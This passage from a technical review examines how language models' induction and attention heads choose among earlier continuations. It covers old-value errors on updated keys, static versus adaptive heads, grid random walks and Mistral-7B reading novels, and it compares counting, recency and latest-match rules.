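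A model that strictly followed a latest-match rule for keys would never return old values. The errors do not fit one simple form of recency weighting either. Chattaraj and Raj found that the intruding values came mostly from early positions when there were few updates, whereas Wang and Sun found recent ones. Changing the question can also reverse the direction of the errors. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) assigned three values to one key, with hundreds of tokens in between, and asked small models for the *first*. All the models failed once the gaps were long enough, and Karim and colleagues attribute such errors largely to a bias towards recent values.

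Neither Wang and Sun nor Chattaraj and Raj examined attention heads. Wang and Sun mention induction heads as a plausible mechanism, but the connection is an inference, and the task format makes it a loose one. The answer follows a phrase such as "The current value of visual art is", so the current token is "is", whereas the values in the list came after the key and a colon. A head that only looked for earlier occurrences of the current token would not find the values. The key's last appearance before the answer is in the question, where no value follows it.

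One of Wang and Sun's controls also suggests that errors have a cause besides competition between values. They kept the list of updates the same length and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two keys and right less than 5% of the time with all 46, even though the number of old values competing with each correct one was the same.

### Attention when updates fail

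*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines the models' internals. In its simplest test, one variable receives a series of values among unrelated lines, and the model has to give the current value. Qwen2.5-7B gave 333 wrong answers, 331 of which were earlier values of the same variable. The table shows how often it chose the most recent earlier value.

| Old values in the prompt | Most recent one, as a share of old-value errors | Share if all were equally likely |
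|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 81% | 25% |
| 8 | 44% | 12.5% |

The preference for recent values is strong, but with eight old values more than half of the errors came from further back. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while the newer GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Newer models can still fail often when they have to work out the current value from a long record. On logs of 2,048 warehouse and software-release operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18.

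Guo and colleagues explain the old-value errors with a one-layer model in which the chance of returning a value equals the attention on it. Suppose that $k$ old values have equal scores and the current value's score is higher by $\Delta$. The current value's share is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With $\Delta = 3$, the latest value gets 83% of the total weight when there are 4 old values and 24% when there are 64. Its advantage over each old value is the same in both cases, but 64 old values have more combined weight than 4. With recency weighting that halves at each step back, the latest value keeps more than half of the total however many old values there are.

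This arithmetic can't be the whole explanation for a model that always outputs its top-ranked token, as the models did in Chattaraj and Raj's tests. A current value with 24% of the attention still outranks each of 64 old values with about 1%. An old value can win only if scores vary between occurrences, and a longer history then gives more chances for some old score to exceed the current one. Guo and colleagues identify one source of this variation. Many language models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes the score of otherwise identical matches a sum of cosines of the distance between query and key. This sum rises and falls with distance, so it can't always favour the nearer occurrence.

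Their measurements link attention to the errors. Of the attention on old and current values, the share on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher, on average across heads, when Qwen failed than when it succeeded. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 1.2 points and could be zero. Shifting attention in selected heads from the old values to the current one raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on preference dialogues from 16% to 95%. This shows that attention can control the answer, but it isn't a general fix because a separate program had to identify the current value first.

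In Pythia-160M, a small model, Guo and colleagues switched off the heads that promoted old values, which corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors on new examples. Switching off random heads in the same layers corrected 8.7%. They did not establish that the heads promoting old values are induction heads. In Qwen, the heads best at copying a value assigned only once overlapped only partly with the heads that attended most to the latest of several assignments. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that in Gemma and Llama models, some heads mainly locate the entry for an entity that has changed, and others mainly fetch its content.

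## Sequences in which the right continuation depends on earlier context

In the tests with updated values, the latest continuation was always the right one, but in ordinary text the right continuation often depends on what came before the current token. "The" may precede a dozen nouns on one page, and neither the latest noun nor the most frequent one is a safe guess. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built random sequences with this property and examined which continuations each induction head attends to. Some heads attend to all the continuations about evenly, as a counting head would.

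### The same tokens in several orders

Each sequence consists of chunks. Every chunk contains the same few tokens in one of several fixed orders, and the orders follow one another at random. With four tokens and the three orders A B C D, B D A C and C A D B, a sequence might run:

A B C D / B D A C / C A D B / B D A C / A B C D / C A D B / B D A

The slashes are only for the reader. The last chunk follows the second order, so the next token is C. But A occurred six times earlier and was followed twice each by B, C and D. A head that matches two tokens matches D A instead, which occurred in the second and fourth chunks and was followed by C both times.

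| Rule | Attention on B | Attention on C | Attention on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Latest match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-token match | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A longer sequence would not help the counting rule. If the orders stay equally common, the right continuation never gets much more than a third of the attention.

Two-token matching can also fail, because a pair of tokens may straddle two chunks. When the sixth chunk reached C A, that pair had already occurred twice. In the third chunk it was followed by D, which is also the correct continuation here, but across the boundary between the fourth and fifth chunks it was followed by B. The two occurrences tie even under the longest-match rule, so the model would need information about where the chunk began to choose between them.

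The main experiment used eight tokens in four random orders, with eight chunks of each order, or 256 tokens in all. For tokens inside a chunk, a counting head would on average give about 35% of its attention to the right continuation, while a head that matched two tokens would give about 80%.

A harder version also fixes the sequence of chunks within larger blocks. If the three orders above are 1, 2 and 3, the blocks might be 1 3 2, 2 1 3 and 3 1 2. Order 3 then follows order 1 in two of the blocks, and order 2 follows it in the other. To predict the first token of the next chunk, a head may have to match the whole current chunk and part of the one before it. These sequences were 512 tokens long, with four-token chunks.

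### Static and adaptive heads

Saanum and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three learned to predict both kinds of sequence accurately from the context, although the tokens were random and the sequences did not resemble text.

The researchers identified induction heads with the usual score on a random sequence repeated once, a test that does not favour any of the rules. They then measured how often each head attended to a continuation from an earlier chunk in the same order. In the harder sequences, they scored only the between-chunk transitions that the block made predictable.

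*Static* induction heads, in earlier layers, attended to continuations from all the orders, while *adaptive* induction heads, in later layers, came to attend mainly to those from the right order. Saanum and colleagues also found adaptive heads in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 and SmolLM3 (3 billion each) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion). Their learning curves average the five best heads in each model, so they show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

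Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the two smaller Qwen2.5 models to chance. The largest stayed above chance but became much less accurate. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect, so the models need induction heads for this task. However, the ablation removed static and adaptive heads together, so it does not show what either group contributes. Static heads may matter even if they never single out the right continuation, because later heads can use their output.

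### San Antonio or San Francisco

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on English sentences. In one prompt, the speaker mentions seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The prompt ends partway through the speaker saying that, after seeing the Alamo, they realised how much they liked "San". Head 19-3 (layer 19, head 3, both counted from zero) attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 2-3 attended to both about equally.

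Matching the preceding tokens can't explain head 19-3's preference, because the last "San" follows "liked", while the earlier ones follow "visited" and "and". The clue is the Alamo, which the prompt links to San Antonio. The model probably also learned this link in training.

Saanum and colleagues wrote 16 such sentences and used each with its two options in both orders, giving 32 prompts. Some require outside knowledge, such as which of Stephen King and Stephen Hawking writes fiction. The adaptive heads again favoured the right continuation, but the static heads did not.

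Using both orders ensures that a head can't do well just by favouring the later option, but it also makes the averages weak evidence that static heads attend evenly. A head that always attended to the latest occurrence would be right in half of the prompts and would also show no preference on average. The San Antonio prompt is better evidence, because such a head would have attended almost entirely to "Francisco".

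### Removing a head that supplies context

An adaptive head needs information about the current context, and Saanum and colleagues looked for the heads that provide it. They trained linear probes on each head's output, averaged over a chunk, to tell whether the chunk had the same order as the previous one. The probes were right more than 90% of the time for several heads, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the larger blocks were less accurate, did better on larger models, and worked only on heads in later layers.

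The researchers call these *context-matching heads*, but the probes test for only part of what an adaptive head needs, because the most recent chunk in the same order may be several chunks back.

Removing all heads with a probe accuracy above 85% sharply reduced the models' accuracy, and their induction heads attended to the right continuations less often. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. Some of this loss would occur even if the removed heads carried no wider context, because at least one of them, head 13-4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, is a previous-token head, and induction heads need such heads to find any continuation.

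A narrower ablation avoids much of this problem. Saanum and colleagues removed only head 13-4 and observed head 14-3, an induction head in the next layer. Head 14-3 still attended mostly to continuations of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to select the ones from the right order. The results were averaged over 84 sequences, and chance was 33%.

Other heads must therefore still have supplied head 14-3 with the token preceding each position, while head 13-4 supplied information about the wider context. Head 13-4 could do this while attending only to the previous token, like the second of the two stacked previous-token heads that Akyürek and colleagues found. Head 14-8 in the Qwen model gets the wider context more directly, by attending to several preceding tokens at once.

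Removing head 13-4 would correspond to setting the strength of the longer matches to zero in the matching formula from *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, so that all continuations of the current token have equal weight. A static head and an adaptive head could therefore use the same mechanism with different inputs. However, the ablation covers only one pair of heads, and head 14-3 may not have divided its attention evenly in each sequence, even though its attention was at chance level on average.

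*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) provides separate evidence that two of these heads matter. It switched off the heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time to find which ones the model relies on to use information from the prompt. Head 13-4 and the static head 2-3 were both among the eight most important. Only one of the eight was also among the ten heads with the highest induction scores.

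### Learning in context or matching more tokens

Saanum and colleagues describe adaptive heads as learning what to attend to, because their accuracy rises over the sequence. A head with a fixed matching rule would also improve at first, because it can't attend to the right continuation until the current order has appeared once. In the main experiment, all four orders take about seven chunks on average to appear. Only a rise well after that point would suggest that the head's rule changes.

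In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and inspected the induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 1 therefore resembles a latest-match head and head 4 a counting head, which is consistent with heads in the same layer following different fixed rules.

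Head 4 behaves like a head that matches a few tokens, which would give equally good matches equal weight and poorer ones less. The longest-match rule would favor the latest repetition, but head 4 does not. Nor does it match on the current token alone, since it almost stopped attending to the third repetition when Saanum and Schulz scrambled it. The evidence consists of attention maps for a single phrase.

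Head 7 changed its behaviour within one prompt. Saanum and Schulz made three scrambled versions of the phrase and repeated each three times in mixed order. The head at first attended evenly to all versions, and later to earlier copies of the current one. Saanum and Schulz suggest that a learning mechanism, perhaps driven by prediction errors, may explain the change. But each version has no earlier copy the first time it appears, so a fixed rule could explain at least part of the change.

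Earlier work on GPT-2 small found two induction heads that need matches of different lengths. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared heads 5.1 and 5.5 on repeated random tokens. With a one-token match, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the continuation, and head 5.1 gave less than 0.3. With longer matches, head 5.1 also gave more than 0.7.

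In a further test, longer matches were taken from real text and the second token back was replaced with a random one, so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the continuation fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43. Both heads are in the same layer, so a head's depth does not fully determine how much context it needs.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that early induction heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 often match exact tokens, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound. Like a literal induction head, it then promotes the token it attends to, in this case a line break. Loose matching could also explain how head 19-3 uses the Alamo to choose between the two cities.

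Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general, so a head that is static on scrambled chunks may be selective elsewhere. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that, in novels, 101 of the 107 Mistral-7B heads that clearly favour one-token matches attend still more to longer matches, and five treat the two about equally.

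### A test that varies the frequencies

Static heads are the most direct sign of counting in language models so far, because the evidence comes from the attention of individual heads. But "Antonio" and "Francisco" each follow "San" only once in the prompt, so counting predicts equal attention to both. A head that gives each distinct continuation the same share, however often it has occurred, would produce the same result, as would a head that attends to any recently mentioned place name.

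The chunk sequences are not a clear test of frequency either, because each order appears equally often in the full sequence. But partway through, one order may have appeared five times and another only twice. The existing data could therefore show whether a static head's attention follows these running counts, but Saanum and colleagues do not break down their results by count.

A direct test would use prompts of random tokens that end in A, with earlier A's followed sometimes by B and sometimes by C. Each A would follow a different token, so that longer matches could not help predict the continuation. The table shows what share of a head's attention on the continuations would go to B if C followed the most recent earlier A.

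| Rule | B once, C once | B 3 times, C once | B 7 times, C once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Equal share for each different continuation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recency weighting that halves at each occurrence | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Latest match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column, for the San Antonio prompt, can't separate the first two rules, but the other columns can. Moving C earlier would change the predictions of the last two rules but not the first two. The shares need to come from each head in each prompt, not from averages.

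The test would also have to check whether the head's attention affects the output. One way is to split its attention equally between B and C and measure how much the model's preference for B falls. If the model uses the frequencies, the preference should fall more when B has occurred seven times than when it has occurred three. The output odds need not be 7 to 1 because, as Gibson and colleagues note, the head's fractions are not yet log-probabilities.

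Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the output half of this test in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Their prompts list coin flips, as in "it landed on heads, then on tails", so the word "on" recurs with two continuations. Without any examples, all the models favoured heads. As the list grew, their predictions moved towards the coin's true bias. Three flips made a clear difference, but even 100 did not remove the error entirely.

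In a second experiment, the coin's probability of heads changed from 75% to 25% after 50 of 100 flips. Gupta and colleagues fitted each model's predictions with a count in which every flip has $\gamma$ times the weight of the next one, so $\gamma = 1$ would mean equal weights. The last column gives the value of the earlier formula for recency weighting, $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, at their estimates of $\gamma$.

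| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Effective number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 21.4 |

These models used more than the latest flip but far fewer than all 100. Instruction tuning shortened Llama's effective memory and lengthened Mistral's, so the recency weighting depends on training as well as architecture. Some recency weighting was useful here because the coin changed, and the same models might weigh flips more evenly if the coin stayed the same.

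Gupta and colleagues also compared the total attention on a group of flips with the accuracy of the model's estimate, and found almost no correlation (0.02 for one group and −0.03 for the other). This does not rule out attention heads that count, because the total combines the few that might count with all the others. Recording each attention head's weights on the same prompts would show whether any of them follow the proportion of heads and tails.

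## Random walks on a grid of words

The coin-flip prompts had only two possible continuations. Park, Lee and colleagues ("In-Context Learning of Representations", or *ICLR*, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a Markov chain with more states. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "math", on a 4 by 4 grid without regard to meaning. A random walk starts at one word and moves at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, chosen with equal probability. The model reads up to 1,400 words in the order of the walk, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and has to predict a neighbour of the current word.

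Nobody had trained Llama on such walks, so any rule it applies must come from its training on text. The walk also gives the model plenty of data. A corner word has two neighbours, any other border word has three and a central word has four, which makes 48 possible steps. All the steps are equally common in a long walk, so each occurs about 29 times in 1,400 tokens.

Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. If $\mathcal{N}(x_t)$ is the set of neighbours of the current word, then

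$$\text{acc}_t = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(x_t)} p(w \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.19, and predicting each word with a probability equal to its overall frequency in the walk would score about 0.21.

Park and colleagues mainly studied the model's internal vectors. They averaged the vectors for each word in a late layer and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most. With enough context, the plot resembled the grid. The vectors of neighbouring words moved closer together shortly before accuracy began to rise, so the researchers concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

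### Removing the heads

Arditi offered a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 post for the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference. Successive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so any word that followed the current word earlier is a valid next word. A head that promotes those earlier followers can therefore produce valid answers without a map of the grid.

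To test this, Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 heads by induction score and, separately, by their attention to the previous token. He then set the outputs of the top heads in each list to zero. The approximate results are averages over 16 walks, one from each starting word.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads from outside both top-32 lists | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
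| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Accuracy was lower without the top induction heads but kept rising as the walk went on, whereas it levelled off without the previous-token heads. This fits the two-step circuit, in which weaker induction heads can partly replace the missing ones but all induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

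The grid-shaped plot survived the removal of 32 induction heads but not of 32 previous-token heads. Arditi therefore regards it as a by-product. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each position, and in this walk that word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many positions, the vector $e_i$ of word $i$ becomes roughly

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e_j$$

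Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors, and the same kind of plot showed a clear grid. He acknowledges that real heads transform what they copy and that the formula doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk.

The ablations are good evidence that the model needs induction circuits for this task. Arditi writes that when a word has had several continuations, the model can combine them and so give every valid neighbour some probability. Once "apple" has been followed by "bird" in one place and by "house" in another, the model can divide its prediction after the next "apple" between the two. That would be counting or something close to it, but the experiments don't test whether the circuits do this. He also selected the induction heads on random sequences repeated once, where counting and copying heads get the same score.

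### Different rules with the same accuracy

Suppose a central word has occurred ten times, and its four neighbours followed it 4, 3, 2 and 1 times. Counting gives the neighbours probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while the latest-match rule gives one of them a probability of 1. Both rules get the maximum score of 1, because the accuracy measure is the total probability given to the neighbours, however it is divided among them.

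The table adds a rule that gives every neighbour seen so far an equal share. It also shows each rule's total variation distance from the observed fractions and from the true probabilities, which are 0.25 each. Akyürek and colleagues used the same measure. The table covers the case where the latest continuation is the rarest one.

| Rule | Prediction | Accuracy | Distance from observed fractions | Distance from true probabilities |
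|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Equal share | 0.25 each | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Latest match | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

A model can score highly even if the current word hasn't appeared before. The walk can turn back, so the word just before the current one is always a valid answer, and a model that always predicted it would score 1 from the second word onwards. Llama's accuracy rises too slowly for this to be its main rule, but it could account for some of the accuracy that remained after the ablations.

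The distance from the observed fractions distinguishes the rules if researchers compute it at each position before averaging, because averages can make copying look like counting. The distance from the true probabilities is less useful because counting does worse on it than equal shares in this example.

The walk also makes counting hard to detect. By the end, a central word has occurred about 117 times, and each of its four neighbours has typically followed it about 21% to 29% of the time. Counting therefore gives almost the same prediction as assigning each neighbour an equal probability. A walk that moved to one neighbour 70% of the time would make the two predictions differ. Even then, the output would be evidence about the whole model, not about any single head.

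The closest published comparisons measure a pretrained model and a counting predictor against the true probabilities, not against each other. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA-13b's error on random four-state chains fell with context along a curve similar to a counting predictor's, but the model improved much less on chains with nine or more states. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), Gemma 2B was about as accurate as counting on a three-state chain and more accurate on a 700-state approximation of Brownian motion, probably because nearby states in the approximation behave alike and counting does not use that similarity. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, reading chains over the ten digits,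 fell between a predictor that uses only the frequencies of single digits and one that counts transitions, and that the larger models did better. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on sequences whose next token depends on a hidden state, and it predicted them more accurately than the best rule based on the last token alone. Pretrained models can therefore estimate probabilities from context, but a model could match a counting predictor's average error and still make different predictions at each position.

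### Why accuracy rises slowly

Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. Their baseline scores 1 if the current word has occurred before and 0 otherwise. If each of $l$ earlier tokens were drawn at random from $n$ words, the probability of a previous occurrence would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

On a grid of 25 words, this baseline gives an accuracy of 87% after 50 tokens and 98% after 100. Llama improved much more slowly. Its accuracy, plotted against the logarithm of the context length, rose slowly at first and then steeply. A second baseline, which requires two occurrences, didn't match Llama's accuracy either. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same accuracy measure and similar reference curves, but treats the curves only as signs of when copying becomes possible.

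The baselines rule out a model that trusts a continuation completely after one or two examples. They don't rule out a head whose evidence builds up. Suppose that attention to the beginning token, or the model's prior expectation of other words, weighs as much as $m$ matches. After $N$ occurrences, accuracy is then

$$\frac{N}{N+m} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln N - \ln m)}}$$

This curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of $N$. With $m = 10$, accuracy is 0.09 after one occurrence, 0.5 after ten and 0.90 after 87, the average number of occurrences per word in 1,400 tokens on the 16-word grid. Because $m$ was chosen to match that last value, the agreement there is not evidence for the formula. But the formula also predicts that accuracy rises later on larger grids, where each word recurs less often, and Park and colleagues observed this.

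A latest-match head of fixed strength would not produce such a curve, because older occurrences add nothing to its prediction. The slow rise is therefore weak evidence for aggregation. It could also occur because the model gradually assigns more probability to the same 16 words, or because it finds longer matches as the walk gets longer.

### Whether the model uses the grid

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested the plotted structure by removing three directions in the model's internal vectors that held most of the grid pattern. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing 32 "copy heads", apparently the previous-token heads, lowered it to 28%, and removing both the heads and the grid directions lowered it to 20%.

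Ransome concludes that the grid pattern is part of how these heads help the model predict. But the directions in which the 16 words differ most also help the model tell the words apart. Three random directions out of 4,096 carry almost none of this information, so the control doesn't show that the loss comes from the grid pattern itself.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 on similar walks. The models reliably continued a walk when the prediction came directly after it. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in their reply, even though the internal pattern was about equally clear in both cases. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these representations are largely inert.

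An induction circuit could explain the difference. Formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the reply, so the current token is no longer the one whose continuations matter. The same was true in the tests with updated values.

### Two graphs in one context

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B infers the structure of the graph as well as using induction. They mixed two walks in segments of 100 tokens, one on the 4 by 4 grid and one on a ring of 16 words, and varied the share of each.

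Their first argument is that the model needed more context to settle on the grid than on the ring. They attribute this to a preference for simpler structures, since the grid has 24 connections and the ring 16, and they assume that induction heads would treat both graphs alike. But a counting head need not do so if its fractions enter the output as logits. With a scale of 10, two equally common continuations each get a logit of 5, while four get 2.5 each. If all other tokens together weigh as much as 100 tokens with a logit of 0, the valid neighbours receive

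$$\frac{2e^{5}}{2e^{5}+100} \approx 0.75 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4e^{2.5}}{4e^{2.5}+100} \approx 0.33$$

The ring would be easier for such a head too, without any preference for simple graphs.

The second argument is that the grid and the ring appeared in perpendicular sets of directions in the internal vectors when the two graphs shared the same words and contributed equally. Kowalyshyn and colleagues expected induction to produce a single blend. But previous-token heads would add both grid and ring neighbours to each word's average, and the two patterns might still appear in different directions. Applying Arditi's mixing formula to the two graphs together would test this, but Kowalyshyn and colleagues report no such control.

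They also paired 200 grid walks with ring walks that ended on the same word, and replaced the model's internal vector at the end of each ring walk with the one from its paired grid walk. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch to the grid's predictions, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. At layers 26 and 30, the replacement even favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring walk.

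Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against the replay of observed transitions, but the inserted vector comes from a grid walk of 1,400 tokens, in which those transitions had almost certainly occurred many times. By layer 30 of 32, most induction heads have already added their predictions to the vector, so moving it moves the finished prediction, whichever mechanism produced it.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) provides a better test of unseen transitions. The walk runs over a hidden 4 by 4 grid, and each place on it produces one of four words at random. After long contexts, a model gave higher logits to words from neighbouring places even when those words had never followed the current word. Neither counting nor copying what followed the current word can produce this result. A looser form of induction might, because words from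 the same place tend to follow the same words, and a head could treat them as partial matches.

The last intervention by Kowalyshyn and colleagues is harder to explain as a transplanted prediction. They averaged the difference between grid and ring vectors over 1,000 contexts of each kind and added a multiple of it to the vectors in new ring walks. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid's, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. A general signal for the type of graph therefore seems to influence the output. The intervention had much less effect on transitions that the context had not shown, so the signal may select among observed continuations more than it supplies new ones.

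Arditi's account has firmer support, because he removed the heads it depends on and accuracy fell sharply, to between 0.30 and 0.40. Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave head ablations to future work. But the accuracy that remained in Arditi's test could come from a second mechanism, and the steering result is a reason to look for one.

Their mixed walks could also help distinguish counting from copying. Suppose both graphs use the same words and each had contributed 650 tokens before the current grid segment, which is now 50 tokens long. About 52% of all transitions come from the grid, so a counting head would divide its attention almost evenly between the graphs. A latest-match head would usually have switched to the grid, because most words have already occurred in the current segment. A recency-weighted head would fall in between. Recording each head's attention through a segment would show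 how quickly it switches, which can't be determined from the total probability on valid neighbours of a single graph.

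## Which earlier occurrence the heads of Mistral-7B choose in novels

Shuffled chunks and random walks repeat a few tokens far more often than ordinary prose does. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Mark Oskin of the University of Washington recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B while it read novels. He wanted the model to handle texts far longer than its context window, so he needed to know which distant tokens it uses. He also tested several ways of choosing one earlier occurrence of the current token and copying its continuation. The continuation that a small group of heads pointed to was a better guide to the model's next prediction than the continuation of the most recent occurrence or of the occurrence with the longest match.

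### Where the attention goes

The census covers 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels. For each head and position, Oskin sorted the attention into categories according to the token that received it. Some categories depend only on distance, such as the tokens 17 to 64 positions back. Others depend on a match, such as the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token.

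He excluded the attention sinks, which took 60% of all attention. He defined sinks broadly, including newlines, the first 64 positions of each passage and any token that takes more than 5% of the attention in its passage. The table shows how the remaining attention is divided.

| Where the attention lands | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and the eight before it | 33.4% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
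| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotation marks | 5.8% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, but matching internal vectors instead of tokens | 1.7% |

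The token after the last occurrence gets 1.7% of the attention outside the sinks, or about 0.7% of all attention. This category contains only the latest continuation, so it doesn't measure all induction. If the current token has occurred ten times, a counting head puts a tenth of its attention on the latest continuation, and the rest is mostly counted as attention to nearby text or distant words.

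Pooling also hides specialised heads. In total, head 18-0 gives about half of its attention to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and head 18-2 gives about a third. Most heads are less specialised. In the median head, the largest category holds 23% of the attention outside the sinks.

### Copying from one occurrence

To see which attention helps predict the model's output, Oskin turned attention into a rule that chooses one earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. He added this prediction to those of a fixed baseline forecaster and measured how much more often the result matched the token that Mistral ranked first, whether or not that token came next in the novel.

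The versions of the rule differ only in how they choose the occurrence. In A B A B A B A C A, for example, the latest occurrence gives C, while a random choice gives B three times out of four. In the main version, the rule copies from the occurrence that 16 "reader heads" attend to. Oskin selected these heads on half of the text and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Thirteen of the 16 were selected both times, all in layers 15 to 22.

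The gains below are in percentage points of agreement with the model.

| Who or what chooses the occurrence | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 reader heads | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| The best rule based only on the text | up to 0.96 | up to 0.96 |
| The latest occurrence | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| All 1,024 heads together | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| A random occurrence | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| The most frequent continuation | 0.16 | 0.62 |

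A gain of 1.56 points corresponds to about 3,700 of the 237,568 positions in the first test. If the reader heads always chose the latest occurrence, they would add exactly as much as the latest-match rule. They added more than twice as much, so they do not always choose the latest occurrence.

Oskin tried four text-based rules. One finds the longest match in the preceding tokens, and another does the same after grouping words into 256 classes. A third uses a learned measure of similarity over the last eight tokens, and the fourth uses recency to break ties. Their gains were within 0.1 points of each other, at 53% to 60% of the gain from the reader heads. Adding the reader heads to the best of these rules gained another 0.90 and 0.94 points, so the heads use something that the text-based rules don't.

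Heads that attend mainly to nearby text helped little with this kind of prediction. Rules based on attention to the current token, the previous token or the tokens 9 to 16 positions back added at most 0.08 points.

### What the baseline has already counted

A counting head would rank the most frequent continuation first. That continuation comes last in the first test, which seems to be evidence against counting, but the result depends on what information the baseline already includes.

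Oskin calls the baseline a "fixed lexical forecaster" and does not give its formula, but he writes that distant copying is the only operation that helps "beyond what a count of earlier occurrences already gives". This implies that the baseline counts earlier continuations. If so, a rule that promotes the most frequent continuation would mostly repeat the baseline's prediction.

Suppose that, out of 100 positions, counting correctly predicts the model's top token at 40 and the latest-match rule does so at 35. If the baseline already predicts 38 of the 40 correctly but only 28 of the 35, counting adds two correct predictions and the latest-match rule adds seven, even though counting is the better predictor.

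The result for the random choice supports this reading. In the first test it added 0.30 points, compared with 0.16 for always choosing the most frequent continuation, even though it usually picks that continuation too and would be expected to do worse when it doesn't. This makes sense if the baseline already supplies frequent continuations, because a random choice can then help by picking a rarer one that happens to be right.

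The reader heads' results also suggest a strong baseline. Their rule made a prediction at about 20% of positions in the first test and was right 47% of the time. In the second test, the figures were 10% and 62%. The rule was therefore right at about 9% and 6% of all positions, but agreement with the model rose by only 1.6 points, so the baseline alone was probably right nearly as often where the rule applied.

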